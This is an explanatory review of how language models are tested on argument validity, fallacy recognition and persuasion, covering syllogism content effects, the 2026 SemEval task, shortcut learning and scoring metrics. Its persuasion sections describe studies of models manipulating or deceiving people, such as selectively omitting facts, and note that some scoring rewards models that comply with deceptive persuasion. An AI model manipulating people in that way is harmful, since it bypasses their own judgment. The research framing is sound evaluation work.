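# Testing argumentation and persuasion in language models: validity, fallacies and audience-tailored rhetoric

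## What do these tests set out to measure?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are computer programs that have learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Researchers test these models on argumentation, which covers both making arguments and telling good ones from bad, and on persuasion, which means changing what somebody believes or does. Most of the tests' vocabulary comes from philosophy, and most of their scoring methods come from statistics and experimental psychology.

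### Arguments and how they fail

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. In "The bakery never opens on Sundays, and tomorrow is Sunday, so the bakery will be shut tomorrow," the two statements before "so" are the premises and the statement after it is the conclusion. People often leave out a premise in conversation. Someone who says only "It'll be shut, tomorrow's Sunday" trusts the listener to supply the first premise.

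The bakery argument is valid because if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. Validity depends only on this link, so the same pattern would be valid for a swimming pool or an embassy. A valid argument with true premises is sound. If the bakery started opening on Sundays last month, the argument is still valid but no longer sound.

A variant of this argument is: "If it's Sunday, the bakery is shut. Tomorrow isn't Sunday. So the bakery will be open tomorrow." The bakery might close on Mondays too, so the premises can be true and the conclusion false. The fault is in the argument's form, so every argument with that form has it. Logicians call such an argument a formal fallacy. This one is called "denying the antecedent", where the antecedent is the "if" part.

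Most everyday arguments are not meant to be valid. "The bakery has been shut on each of the last thirty Sundays, so it will be shut this Sunday" is an inductive argument: its premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. Such arguments can be stronger or weaker (thirty Sundays are better evidence than three), and new information can defeat them, such as a poster announcing a special Sunday opening, whereas no extra premise can make a valid argument invalid. This matters for testing because a model that labels the bakery argument "invalid" is right by the logician's definition but has given a sensible inference the same label as a terrible one.

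An informal fallacy fails because of its content, its evidence or its relevance. "The bakery was shut last Sunday, so it never opens on Sundays" is a hasty generalisation. "Ravi says it opens on Sundays, but Ravi is behind with his rent, so it must be shut" is an *ad hominem*, because it attacks Ravi without addressing his claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy, formal or informal, as an argument that seems better than it really is. The entry includes begging the question, which shows that a fallacy can be logically valid. "The bakery will be shut tomorrow because it won't be open" is valid because the premise restates the conclusion, but it gives nobody a reason to believe that conclusion.

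Many informal fallacies have the same form as a reasonable argument. "The baker says the shop is shut on Sundays, so it is" relies on someone in a position to know. If the speaker is a film star instead of the baker, the same pattern becomes an appeal to the wrong authority. Theorists call a recurring pattern like this an argument scheme, and they judge each use of it by asking critical questions, such as whether the speaker is an expert on the subject. The answer often depends on facts that the argument doesn't state, which is one reason people disagree about which arguments to label as fallacies.

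### Cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness

Validity and soundness are too strict for most real arguments, and they leave out the audience. A broader division that goes back to Aristotle separates logical, dialectical and rhetorical arguments. Logical arguments prove a conclusion from true premises. Dialectical arguments start from plausible or widely accepted premises and aim to convince an opponent by reason. Rhetorical arguments start from opinions the audience already holds and aim to persuade it. Scholars still disagree about how the three fields fit together. Blair's *Rhetoric, Dialectic, and Logic as Related to Argument* (2012) treats rhetoric as the theory of arguments in speeches, dialectic as the theory of arguments in conversations, and logic as the theory of good reasoning in both.

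Test makers use the account of argument quality in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017). The paper surveys the existing theories and reduces them to three standards, each with its own parts.

| Standard | Old field | When an argument meets it | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Logic | Its premises are worthy of belief, bear on the conclusion, and together give enough reason to draw it | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
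| Effectiveness | Rhetoric | It brings the target audience round to the author's stance, or confirms the audience in it | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style, arrangement |
| Reasonableness | Dialectic | It helps to settle the issue in a way the audience can accept | Acceptability and relevance to the wider debate, rebuttal of foreseeable objections |

Cogency is looser than soundness in two ways. The premises need only be rationally worthy of belief, because their truth is often unknown. They also need only give enough support for the conclusion, so the argument from thirty Sundays qualifies. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the same three standards when it has models compare arguments in pairs.

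An argument can meet one standard and fail another. Wachsmuth and colleagues give the example of arguing that everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, and that execution violates it. The reasoning is coherent and the wording is clear, but some readers will reject the first premise, and others will think a different argument matters more. For a simpler case, suppose Dana plans to walk to the bakery on Sunday and a friend wants to talk her out of it.

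| | Dana stays at home | Dana goes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Cogent** | "I walk past every week, and it's been shut the last thirty Sundays." | The same thirty Sundays, recited date by date while Dana puts on her coat |
| **Not cogent** | "No decent baker would open on a Sunday, and you look worn out." | "It'll be shut. The baker's a Capricorn." |

The two upper cells contain the same evidence and differ only in delivery. Someone who knows only that Dana stayed at home cannot tell whether she heard a good argument or a bad one.

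In practice, good reasoning and persuasive success often go together. O'Keefe's *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006), which draws on decades of persuasion experiments, reports that speakers are commonly more persuasive when they state their position clearly, spell out their evidence and refute opposing arguments. His follow-up article, *Potential Conflicts between Normatively-Responsible Advocacy and Successful Social Influence* (2007), discusses findings where what works may differ from what a responsible advocate ought to do. The subject also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from an online debating forum that facts can change minds, but also research in which people hold on to political, religious or moral beliefs that they see as part of who they are.

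### Persuasion and manipulation

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, define persuasion as an intentional effort to influence someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication that appeals to their own decision-making. This definition covers both honest and dishonest methods but excludes force, such as locking Dana's front door to keep her at home.

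The word "intentional" is hard to apply to a computer program. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, leave open whether a model can intend anything and look instead at whether its output changes with its instructions and rewards. This difficulty seldom matters in experiments, because researchers usually state the goal in the model's instructions.

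Persuasion includes rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adds that it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's own scrutiny. Manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how a person decides, or bypasses their reasoning. Manipulation that works by creating a false belief is deception, as when the friend shows Dana a forged closing notice.

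The border is not sharp. Jones and Bergen mention the selective use of facts. The friend could list thirty closed Sundays without mentioning the poster announcing that this one is different, and every sentence would be true. The word "covert" is also a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that people commonly count nagging and guilt trips as manipulation, although the target can hardly fail to notice them. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Jones and Bergen keep the covert-influence account, and Dementaviciute and colleagues follow them, so a model that openly wears people down may fall outside their definition.

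Manipulation is also a different fault from bad reasoning. A friend who sincerely believes in the Capricorn argument reasons badly but isn't manipulating anyone. The friend who hides the poster is manipulating, yet a reader marking the text for cogency could easily give it full marks.

### Four tasks for a model

The simplest task is to classify an argument. The model reads a short text and decides whether the argument is valid, whether it contains a fallacy, or which fallacy from a list it contains. People have chosen the correct answers beforehand, so the model is scored by counting how many of its answers match.

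Withstanding an argument is a separate task. The model starts from a position, often a correct answer to a factual question, and researchers record whether it changes that position when someone makes a bad argument against it. With only bad arguments, a model that never changes its mind would get a perfect score, so a fair test also includes good arguments that should change its position.

In a writing task, the model writes its own argument, and a human or another model judges it. Dementaviciute and colleagues describe one method in which the model writes a justification for one of two arguments on the same side of a debate. A language model acting as judge then compares the justification with a reference text by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

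A persuasion test needs someone to persuade, whom researchers call the persuadee. In another method from that comparison, the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat, and the simulated person fills in a questionnaire about their intentions after the first round and again after the last. Akbulut and colleagues used 10,101 real people. When both parties are models, the conversation tests both the persuader's skill and the persuadee's resistance, so a high success rate may reflect a strong persuader or a persuadee that is easily persuaded.

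### How the scores work

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose a test has 100 arguments, 10 with a fallacy and 90 without. Model A answers "no fallacy" every time and scores 90%. Model B finds 8 of the 10 fallacies but wrongly flags 12 of the others, so it scores 86%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
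| F1 for "fallacy" | 0 | 0.53 |
| F1 for "no fallacy" | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

By accuracy the model that has detected nothing wins. F1 corrects this by combining two fractions. Precision is the share of a model's "fallacy" verdicts that are right, for Model B 8 out of 20, or 0.4. Recall is the share of actual fallacies it finds, 8 out of 10, or 0.8. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

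which gives 0.64 / 1.2, or 0.53. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the categories, so a rare category weighs as much as a common one. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025) prefers it to accuracy for this reason.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that two different formulas are both called macro-F1. The alternative formula averages precision and recall over the categories before combining them. It would give Model B 0.75, a small change, but the gap between the two formulas can reach 0.5. Opitz notes in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) that precision depends on how common each category is in the test set, a weakness that macro-F1 shares. If half of the 100 arguments had been fallacious, Model B would have scored 0.83 with the same rates of detection and false alarm.

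Researchers usually measure persuasion as a shift in belief. Akbulut and colleagues had participants rate their belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model. If the average rises from 40 to 52, the shift is 12 points, often reported as 12 percentage points. Relative to the starting value, that is a rise of 30 per cent, not 12 per cent. Some of the shift might have happened without the model. If the average in a control group that only reads information cards rises from 40 to 45, the model's own contribution is 7 points. The average also doesn't show how the shift is distributed. An average shift of 12 points can mean that everybody moved a little, or that one person in five moved by 60 points and the rest did not move.

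To measure a pairwise win rate, researchers show a judge pairs of texts and ask which text in each pair is better. If the judge prefers Model A's text in 30 pairs out of 50, Model A's win rate against its rival is 60%, where 50% would mean no difference. With many competitors, researchers often fit a Bradley–Terry model, a formula that assigns each competitor a strength and uses the difference between two strengths to calculate the probability that one beats the other. Win rates are relative, so one essay can beat another even if both are poor.

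Rank correlation compares two tests by the order in which they place the same models. The common version, Spearman's, takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks and computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models. Suppose one test ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. Two models have moved by one place each, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0.

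### Can one skill earn another skill's score?

None of these scores shows how the model got it. A model might spot fallacies from telltale phrases without following the reasoning, or resist bad arguments only because it rarely changes its answer. It might win comparisons because its prose is smooth, and shift beliefs by leaving out facts that don't support its case. Scores can also understate a model's ability. Dementaviciute and colleagues counted a refusal as zero persuasion, so a capable model that refuses to deceive people can rank below a weak one that complies. Psychologists call the underlying issue construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. For tests of argument, this depends on whether they separate the quality of the reasoning from the quality of the wording.

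Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, tried to measure the two side by side. They staged 192 political debates among 13 students and nine systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, models from 2024 and 2025. Crowd workers who read excerpts ranked all nine systems above every student. Under the rules of a formal theory of debate, the systems did much worse and the students were competitive with them. The formal ranking also has a loophole, because a debate produces a winner only when one side concedes or withdraws its opening claim, so a debater can avoid losing by never doing either.

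## Can models tell a valid argument from an invalid one?

Validity depends only on an argument's form, so good wording and agreeable content should not affect it. This makes it the easiest part of argument quality to test separately. Most validity tests use syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion and relate three categories through four types of sentence: all X are Y, no X are Y, some X are Y, and some X are not Y. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, count 256 possible forms, of which 24 are valid if every category has at least one member. A researcher can look up the right answer for each form and fill it with any content.

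### Logic against belief

The argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" is invalid, even though all three sentences are true. That roses are flowers doesn't follow from the fact that both need water. Replacing roses with cats gives an argument of the same form, "All flowers need water. Cats need water. So cats are flowers," which has true premises and a false conclusion.

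The argument "All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. So whales can walk" has a false conclusion, but it is valid, because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. It is still unsound, because its first premise is false.

Researchers use four groups of syllogisms, because a test with only believable valid arguments and unbelievable invalid ones could not distinguish judging by logic from judging by belief. Logic and belief lead to the same answer in those two groups. They lead to different answers in the other two, which contain valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and invalid arguments with believable ones, as in the rose and whale arguments. The content effect is the accuracy where logic and belief agree minus the accuracy where they conflict. It is 0 for judgments based purely on logic and 100 percentage points for judgments based purely on belief.

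People's judgements of validity depend heavily on whether they believe the conclusion. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), 24 students read short passages on subjects such as smoking and police dogs and judged whether a conclusion followed. The researchers varied believability by swapping the terms. Separate raters gave "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" 6.25 out of 7 for believability, and "Some cigarettes are not addictive" 2.81. The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed. When the two conflicted, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and rejected only 8% of the invalid arguments with believable ones, an average accuracy of 27%. The content effect, which is the gap between 92% and 27%, was therefore 65 points. Evans and colleagues thought that some of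 the students' explanations rationalised answers they had already reached from belief.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in early models, including Google's Chinchilla and PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Every model judged syllogisms more accurately when the logically correct answer agreed with common beliefs. Like people, the models erred mostly by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The researchers detected no significant effect of belief on accuracy in much easier inferences, such as working out that seas are smaller than puddles if puddles are bigger than seas, so a test that is too easy can hide the bias.

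Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, still found this effect in ten openly available models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They ran each model twice, once asking for an immediate answer and once asking it to reason step by step first. The table compares the accuracy of two of these models with that of the 1983 students. The students judged different syllogisms, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

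| | Students | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 92% | 98% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 61% | 93% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, believable | 8% | 68% | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| **Content effect (points)** | 65 | 35 | 10 | 21 | 1 |

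Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the bias, but it does not always prevent it. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote out logical-looking steps and still arrived at the believable answer, much like the rationalising students. That experiment capped the reasoning at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which may have limited how much the steps could help.

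Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A model represents each text as a long list of numbers. The researchers computed a "validity direction" by taking the difference between the average list for arguments a model judged valid and the average for those it judged invalid. They computed a "truth direction" in the same way from statements the model judged true or false. They found that the models had partly merged validity with truth. The two directions overlapped considerably, with a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and adding the truth direction to a model's internal numbers made it judge arguments valid that it had previously judged invalid.

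### The 2026 competition

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language technology, made this problem one of its tasks for 2026. The training data were 960 English syllogisms balanced across the four groups, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026). The simplest subtask was to judge validity in English. A harder one added irrelevant premises, and entrants also had to identify the relevant ones. Two more subtasks repeated these in twelve languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

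The organisers ranked entries by a combined score:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

SemEval's content effect is broader than the one defined above. It also includes the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, and it counts the size of every gap regardless of direction. A model that always answers "valid" has a content effect of 0 by the simpler definition and 50 by SemEval's.

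At least nine teams scored perfectly on judging validity in English, and three did so in twelve languages. On the subtask that added irrelevant premises, two teams scored perfectly in English. None did on the multilingual version, where the best entry judged every argument correctly but sometimes selected the wrong premises.

A system can get a perfect score here without a language model doing all the reasoning. Muhamad and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form such as "All B are A. All C are A. All C are B." An ordinary computer program then looked the form up in a table of valid ones. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also got a perfect score on English validity with a lookup table. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that relied on training with synthetic examples and shared first place on two other subtasks.

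Gemini 3 Flash working alone was right 98.4% of the time on English validity, with a content effect of 2.1. Its combined score was only 46 out of 100, which looks like evidence of serious bias. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, showed that it isn't. The English test had just 191 syllogisms, about 48 in each group, so a few random mistakes will almost never fall evenly. They derived the content effect to expect from a model with no bias at all, an accuracy of *a* and *N* syllogisms in each group:

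expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*)).

For a model with Gemini's accuracy, this gives about 2.0, almost exactly what Muhamad and colleagues measured. Only four of the submissions had a content effect larger than chance would easily produce.

Luck mattered a lot near the top of the leaderboard. Two teams that each made only one mistake (99.5% accuracy) scored 58, while a team whose four mistakes were spread evenly across the groups scored 96.

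The answer key has problems too. Gemini called this argument valid: "No bikes are cars. All bikes are vehicles. So some vehicles are bikes." It is labelled invalid in the key, and Muhamad and colleagues attributed Gemini's answer to the believable conclusion. But the organisers had confirmed that entrants could assume that the categories have members, and if there are bikes and all of them are vehicles, some vehicles must be bikes. Gemini was therefore right by the definition of validity used here. Kartáč and colleagues found an argument of the same form about birds, and noted that it is logically valid although it breaks the traditional rules for building a syllogism. In the practice data, ten of their system's 21 "errors" came from plainly wrong labels.

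### A near-human score from the word "not"

An earlier test shows how a model can score well without following arguments at all. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, gave models a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants. A warrant is a usually unstated premise that links the reason to the claim. The model had to choose the warrant that made the reason support the claim. One item looked like this:

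| | |
|---|---|
| **Reason** | People can choose not to use Google. |
| **Claim** | Google is not a harmful monopoly. |
| **Correct warrant** | Other search engines don't redirect to Google. |
| **Wrong warrant** | All other search engines redirect to Google. |

The task seemed to demand both reasoning and knowledge of the world. In a 2018 competition, only one system scored above 60%, where guessing would score 50%. Then BERT, a Google language model from 2018, reached 77% in its best run, three points below the average for people without training in the task.

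Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted that BERT knew enough about search engines and monopolies to pick the correct warrant. They looked at which words appeared in the correct warrants. In 64% of the items, only one of the two warrants contained "not", and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. Other common words were weaker clues.

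To test whether BERT depended on such hints, they trained it on the warrants alone, without the reason or the claim. It is impossible to tell from the warrants alone which one connects the reason to the claim, yet BERT still reached 71%. Restoring only the reason added four points and restoring only the claim added two. Added to the 71%, these gains account for BERT's full 77%.

Niven and Kao then balanced the hints by adding a mirror image of every item, with the claim negated and the other warrant correct. If the claim is "Google *is* a harmful monopoly", the correct warrant is that other search engines all redirect to Google. Each warrant is now correct once and wrong once, so the word "not" no longer helps predict the answer. Anyone who follows the argument should find the mirrored items no harder. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%.

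Habernal and colleagues had nearly discovered this. When they added mirrored items to their training data, they saw their models' accuracy fall to chance, and they concluded that models could not solve the task from words and phrases alone. But they left the test items unbalanced, so a later model could still use the hints.

The method applies to any test of reasoning. The researcher thinks of a shortcut, then either hides the information needed to reason out the answer or changes the items so that the shortcut no longer works. Syllogism tests do this for believability by combining valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. If the four groups are equal in size, someone who judges only by whether the conclusion is believable gets 50%.

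*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) presents every validity problem both in English and in nonsense words ("All raths are uffish"). Average accuracy was 83% in English and 84% in nonsense, so the models were not relying on the meanings of the words. But the English problems were not designed to make believable conclusions conflict with valid ones, so this control doesn't rule out a content effect, in which models judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

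The same researchers also asked models to prove an argument invalid by constructing a countermodel, a small imaginary world where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For the rose argument, this could be a world with one tulip and one rose, where both need water but only the tulip is a flower. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 86% on validity and 10% on countermodels. Across all the models, most of the failed countermodels were properly written but did not refute the argument, so difficulty with the format explains only part of the gap. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model trained to reason at length, scored about 99% on both tasks. For older models, a good validity score was weak evidence that they could explain what was wrong with an invalid argument.

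### Giving the logic to a solver

Another approach is to let the model translate and leave the reasoning to a solver, a program that applies the rules of logic mechanically. In logical notation the rose argument becomes:

- ∀*x* (Flower(*x*) → NeedsWater(*x*))
- ∀*x* (Rose(*x*) → NeedsWater(*x*))
- Therefore ∀*x* (Rose(*x*) → Flower(*x*))

The first line is "for every *x*, if *x* is a flower, then *x* needs water." A solver searches for a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The argument is invalid if the solver finds such a case and valid if it can show that none exists. The solver does not use background knowledge about roses, so the content effect can enter only through the translation.

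LINC and Logic-LM, two systems from 2023, already used a language model to translate arguments into formulas and a solver to do the logic. Kartáč and colleagues tried this approach with a small model, Qwen3 4B. Alone, it judged 84% of English syllogisms correctly, with a content effect of about 15 points on SemEval's measure. With a solver, accuracy rose to 96% and the content effect fell to about 2. When they gave the model the finished formulas and had it do the solver's job, accuracy dropped to 79%, so this model was much better at translating arguments than at doing the logic.

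Translation errors are then the main risk. "It is not true that any flower is a plant" can mean that some flowers are not plants or that none are, and Kartáč and colleagues' system chose a different reading from the answer key's. Their model also once translated "not a computer" as a new category, "noncomputer", which the solver could not connect to "computer" in the premises. Muhamad and colleagues describe a valid argument about dogs, canines and poodles that no longer worked in French because the translation used *chien* for both "dog" and "canine".

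A solver also cannot check whether the premises it receives are correct. *ForEx* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied formal checking to models' explanations of their fallacy labels, whereas an earlier system, NL2FOL, translated the fallacious arguments themselves. Fifteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled 107 short texts about climate change and explained each label. The ForEx system turned each explanation into code for Lean 4, a program that checks proofs, and repaired the code up to four times if it failed. For most models, more than 90% of the outputs passed, but only about 20% of the labels matched those chosen by people.

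The gap is less surprising given what Lean checks. One text reads, "There's very strange things going on on planet Earth right now." Its code contains a rule that vague evidence, an unspecific claim and a broad conclusion add up to a faulty generalisation, and then assumes that the text has all three features. Lean confirms that the label follows from these assumptions, but doesn't check whether they fit the text. Given a suitable rule, it would also confirm an obviously wrong label. Huang and colleagues state that a pass certifies only the translated explanation. They suggest that some of the mismatched labels may be reasonable alternative readings, though their experiment cannot show which ones are.

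### Premises that nobody states

Unstated premises in everyday arguments cause a deeper problem for translation. Logicians call an argument with a missing premise an enthymeme. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) gives the example "The weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella." If *r* stands for the forecast and *u* for taking the umbrella, a solver will classify the argument as invalid because *u* does not follow from *r*. Adding the premise *r* → *u*, "if the report predicts rain, you should take an umbrella", makes the argument valid.

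Adding a missing premise can make any argument valid. "The baker's a Capricorn, so the bakery will be shut" becomes valid with the premise "If the baker's a Capricorn, the bakery will be shut." A solver that allows any added premise will therefore classify every argument as valid, and one that allows none will classify most arguments people make as invalid. It matters whether the speaker meant the added premise and whether anyone should believe it, but a solver can't determine either from the argument's form.

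Feng and Hunter use DeepSeek V3.2 to write one to three statements linking a premise to a claim. Software then translates the premise, links and claim into logic for a solver. The model also writes unhelpful links, which lead to a neutral or opposite conclusion, and the researchers test whether the system picks the helpful ones. This test resembles the choice between two warrants in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, except that a model wrote the options.

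The system also has to recognise when different words express the same idea. Given "A tiger is walking in the cage", it should accept "A tiger is moving". It scores the similarity of "tiger walk" and "tiger move" at 0.85 and treats them as the same statement because the score is above a threshold of 0.6. But the score is the same in both directions, so this step would also let the system infer that a moving tiger is walking, when it might be swimming. Stricter matching would avoid such errors but miss good everyday inferences.

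### What remains hard in everyday language

By the autumn of 2026, the most advanced AI systems could write mathematical proofs that a computer can check, so a two-premise syllogism is easy for them. Their remaining difficulties come from the way an argument is worded.

In the SemEval subtasks, Gemini 3 Flash working alone judged validity correctly 97% of the time in twelve languages, but only 87% of the time when the arguments also contained irrelevant premises. It often picked out the kind of sentence, common in ordinary conversation, that is related to the subject but plays no part in the argument.

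Syllogism tests also don't check whether a model withdraws a conclusion when new information defeats it. Most everyday conclusions can be defeated this way. For example, a poster announcing a special Sunday opening defeats the conclusion that a place is closed that day. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise their conclusions, and reports confirmation bias, a tendency to hold on to an earlier belief when new evidence goes against it. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning.

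GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, showed almost four times as much of this bias on problems with rules about what is usually true as on simpler problems about what members of a category inherit from it. The harder problems included chains of exceptions and contradictory sources. Reasoning at length before answering suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B, much as step-by-step reasoning had reduced the content effect in the smaller related model.

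## How well do models recognise informal fallacies?

People have to judge whether each everyday argument is fallacious, whereas a researcher can look up whether a syllogism is valid. Results on fallacy recognition therefore depend heavily on where the examples came from and who labelled them.

Researchers test models on three tasks. In detection, the model decides whether a text contains a fallacy. In classification, the model is told that the text contains a fallacy and picks the type from a list. In localisation, it marks the words that make up the fallacy. For the text "I love that bakery. It was shut last Sunday, so it never opens on Sundays," the correct answers are "yes", "hasty generalisation" and the second sentence.

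Localisation scores can understate how well a model finds fallacies. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 argumentation tasks from 33 older datasets, gives credit only if the model marks exactly the same words as the answer key. If the key marked a whole sentence and the model marked only the second half, "so it never opens on Sundays", the model would be scored as missing one fallacy and raising one false alarm, although it had found the mistake.

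Classifying a fallacy can be easier than detecting one. Someone told that an argument citing a doctor's opinion contains a fallacy can guess "appeal to authority" without knowing anything about the doctor. To decide whether the argument is fallacious, they would need to know whether the doctor is an expert on the subject.

Fallacy datasets usually label arguments without a fallacy "valid". Most of these arguments are not deductively valid, so "reasonable" is a better label.

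### Quizzes, comments and joke questions

LOGIC, a dataset from 2022, has 2,449 short examples of 13 types of fallacy, mostly from educational websites such as Quizizz. In one, a student concludes that her necklace makes her pass exams because she has passed every time she wore it. Quiz writers want students to see the mistake, so the examples are clearer than most real arguments. Some labels are broad. Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, point out that "hasty generalisation" also covers slippery slopes, which predict a chain of worsening events without good evidence. LOGIC also contains no reasonable arguments, so a model is not penalised for labelling every argument fallacious.

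CoCoLoFa (2024) contains 7,706 comments on news stories, including reasonable arguments as well as fallacies. Crowd workers wrote the comments with help from a language model, and each comment contains one of eight types of fallacy or none. The workers did not always succeed in writing a fallacy on purpose. In a sample of 237 comments, experts found 12 that looked like fallacies but were reasonable. *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) reports that small models trained on CoCoLoFa reach an F1 of about 0.86 on its test set.

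Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, considered quiz examples too easy and looked for subtler ones on a Reddit forum for bad science questions. They reviewed the 2,500 most popular posts and kept 502. In one, a user asks why meteors always land in craters. The researchers made the reasoning explicit by rewriting the question as an argument that craters must cause meteors, because people find meteors in craters. They labelled each post with one or more of 14 types of fallacy, but three types made up about 80% of the labels.

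SMARTYPAT generates more examples of the rare fallacy types, using rules written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. One rule describes the mistake of applying an instruction beyond its sensible limits. It requires an object with an instruction on it, a reasonable reading of the instruction, and an unreasonable one. A shampoo bottle that says "lather, rinse, repeat" fits the rule, because the reasonable reading is to wash once or twice and the unreasonable one is to wash forever. Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, proposes new facts of this kind. Prolog keeps the combinations that satisfy the rule, and a language model turns them into sentences.

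GPT-4o, as the judge, rated these sentences 38% higher on average than sentences Claude wrote without the rules. But Prolog cannot check whether a reading is unreasonable, just as Lean could not check the assumptions behind a fallacy label.

### Does more reasoning help?

Xu and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on the 502 Reddit posts, mixed with 502 sentences without fallacies. DeepSeek V3, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, had the best detection score, an F1 of 0.934. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored about 0.85. The models missed almost no fallacies but raised many false alarms. Claude 3.7, for example, found a fallacy in the advice that beginners should start with a flat board. A model that caught every fallacy in this test would score 0.85 if it also flagged about 35% of the fallacy-free sentences, and 0.934 if it flagged about 14%.

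The researchers concluded that excessive reasoning hurts detection, because the model looks for faults until it finds one. The evidence for this is weak. V3 and R1 may differ in other ways besides how long they reason. Claude 3.7 with and without its extended thinking mode is a cleaner comparison, and those scores differed by one point (0.863 against 0.873). OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, came third of the nine. The harmless sentences also came from general web pages, so a model could partly tell them apart from joke questions by their style.

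Reasoning seemed to help more with classification. Each model listed the fallacy types it identified, most likely first. A correct label in position *i* earned 1/*i* points, and a wrong one lost 1/*i* points. Naming only the right type therefore earns 1 point, while adding two wrong types after it reduces the score to 1 − 1/2 − 1/3, or 0.17. On this measure o3-mini came first and R1 beat V3. Extended thinking improved Claude 3.7's score on the Reddit posts but worsened it on the generated sentences. The formula also favours short lists, and Xu and colleagues attribute the strong result of xAI's Grok-2 to its caution in listing types.

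Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Follow My Lead*, gave models a procedure for identifying 232 types of fallacy and tested them on one statement for each type. They broke each definition into simple yes-or-no questions and told the models to choose a fallacy whose questions all had the right answers. In another version, the models also consulted a map of easily confused fallacies, such as quoting someone out of context and changing a sentence's meaning by stressing a particular word.

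| Accuracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 42.2% | 44.0% | 43.5% |
| Broad category first, then narrower ones | 25.9% | 25.9% | 24.6% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 55.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% |
| Yes-or-no questions and map | 62.9% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

The models did badly when they started with a broad category, because they rarely went back to correct an early mistake. The yes-or-no questions alone helped Claude and hurt the other two models. All three did best with the map, but Wang and colleagues had drawn it from the models' own mistakes on the same 232 statements, so the gain on new statements might be smaller.

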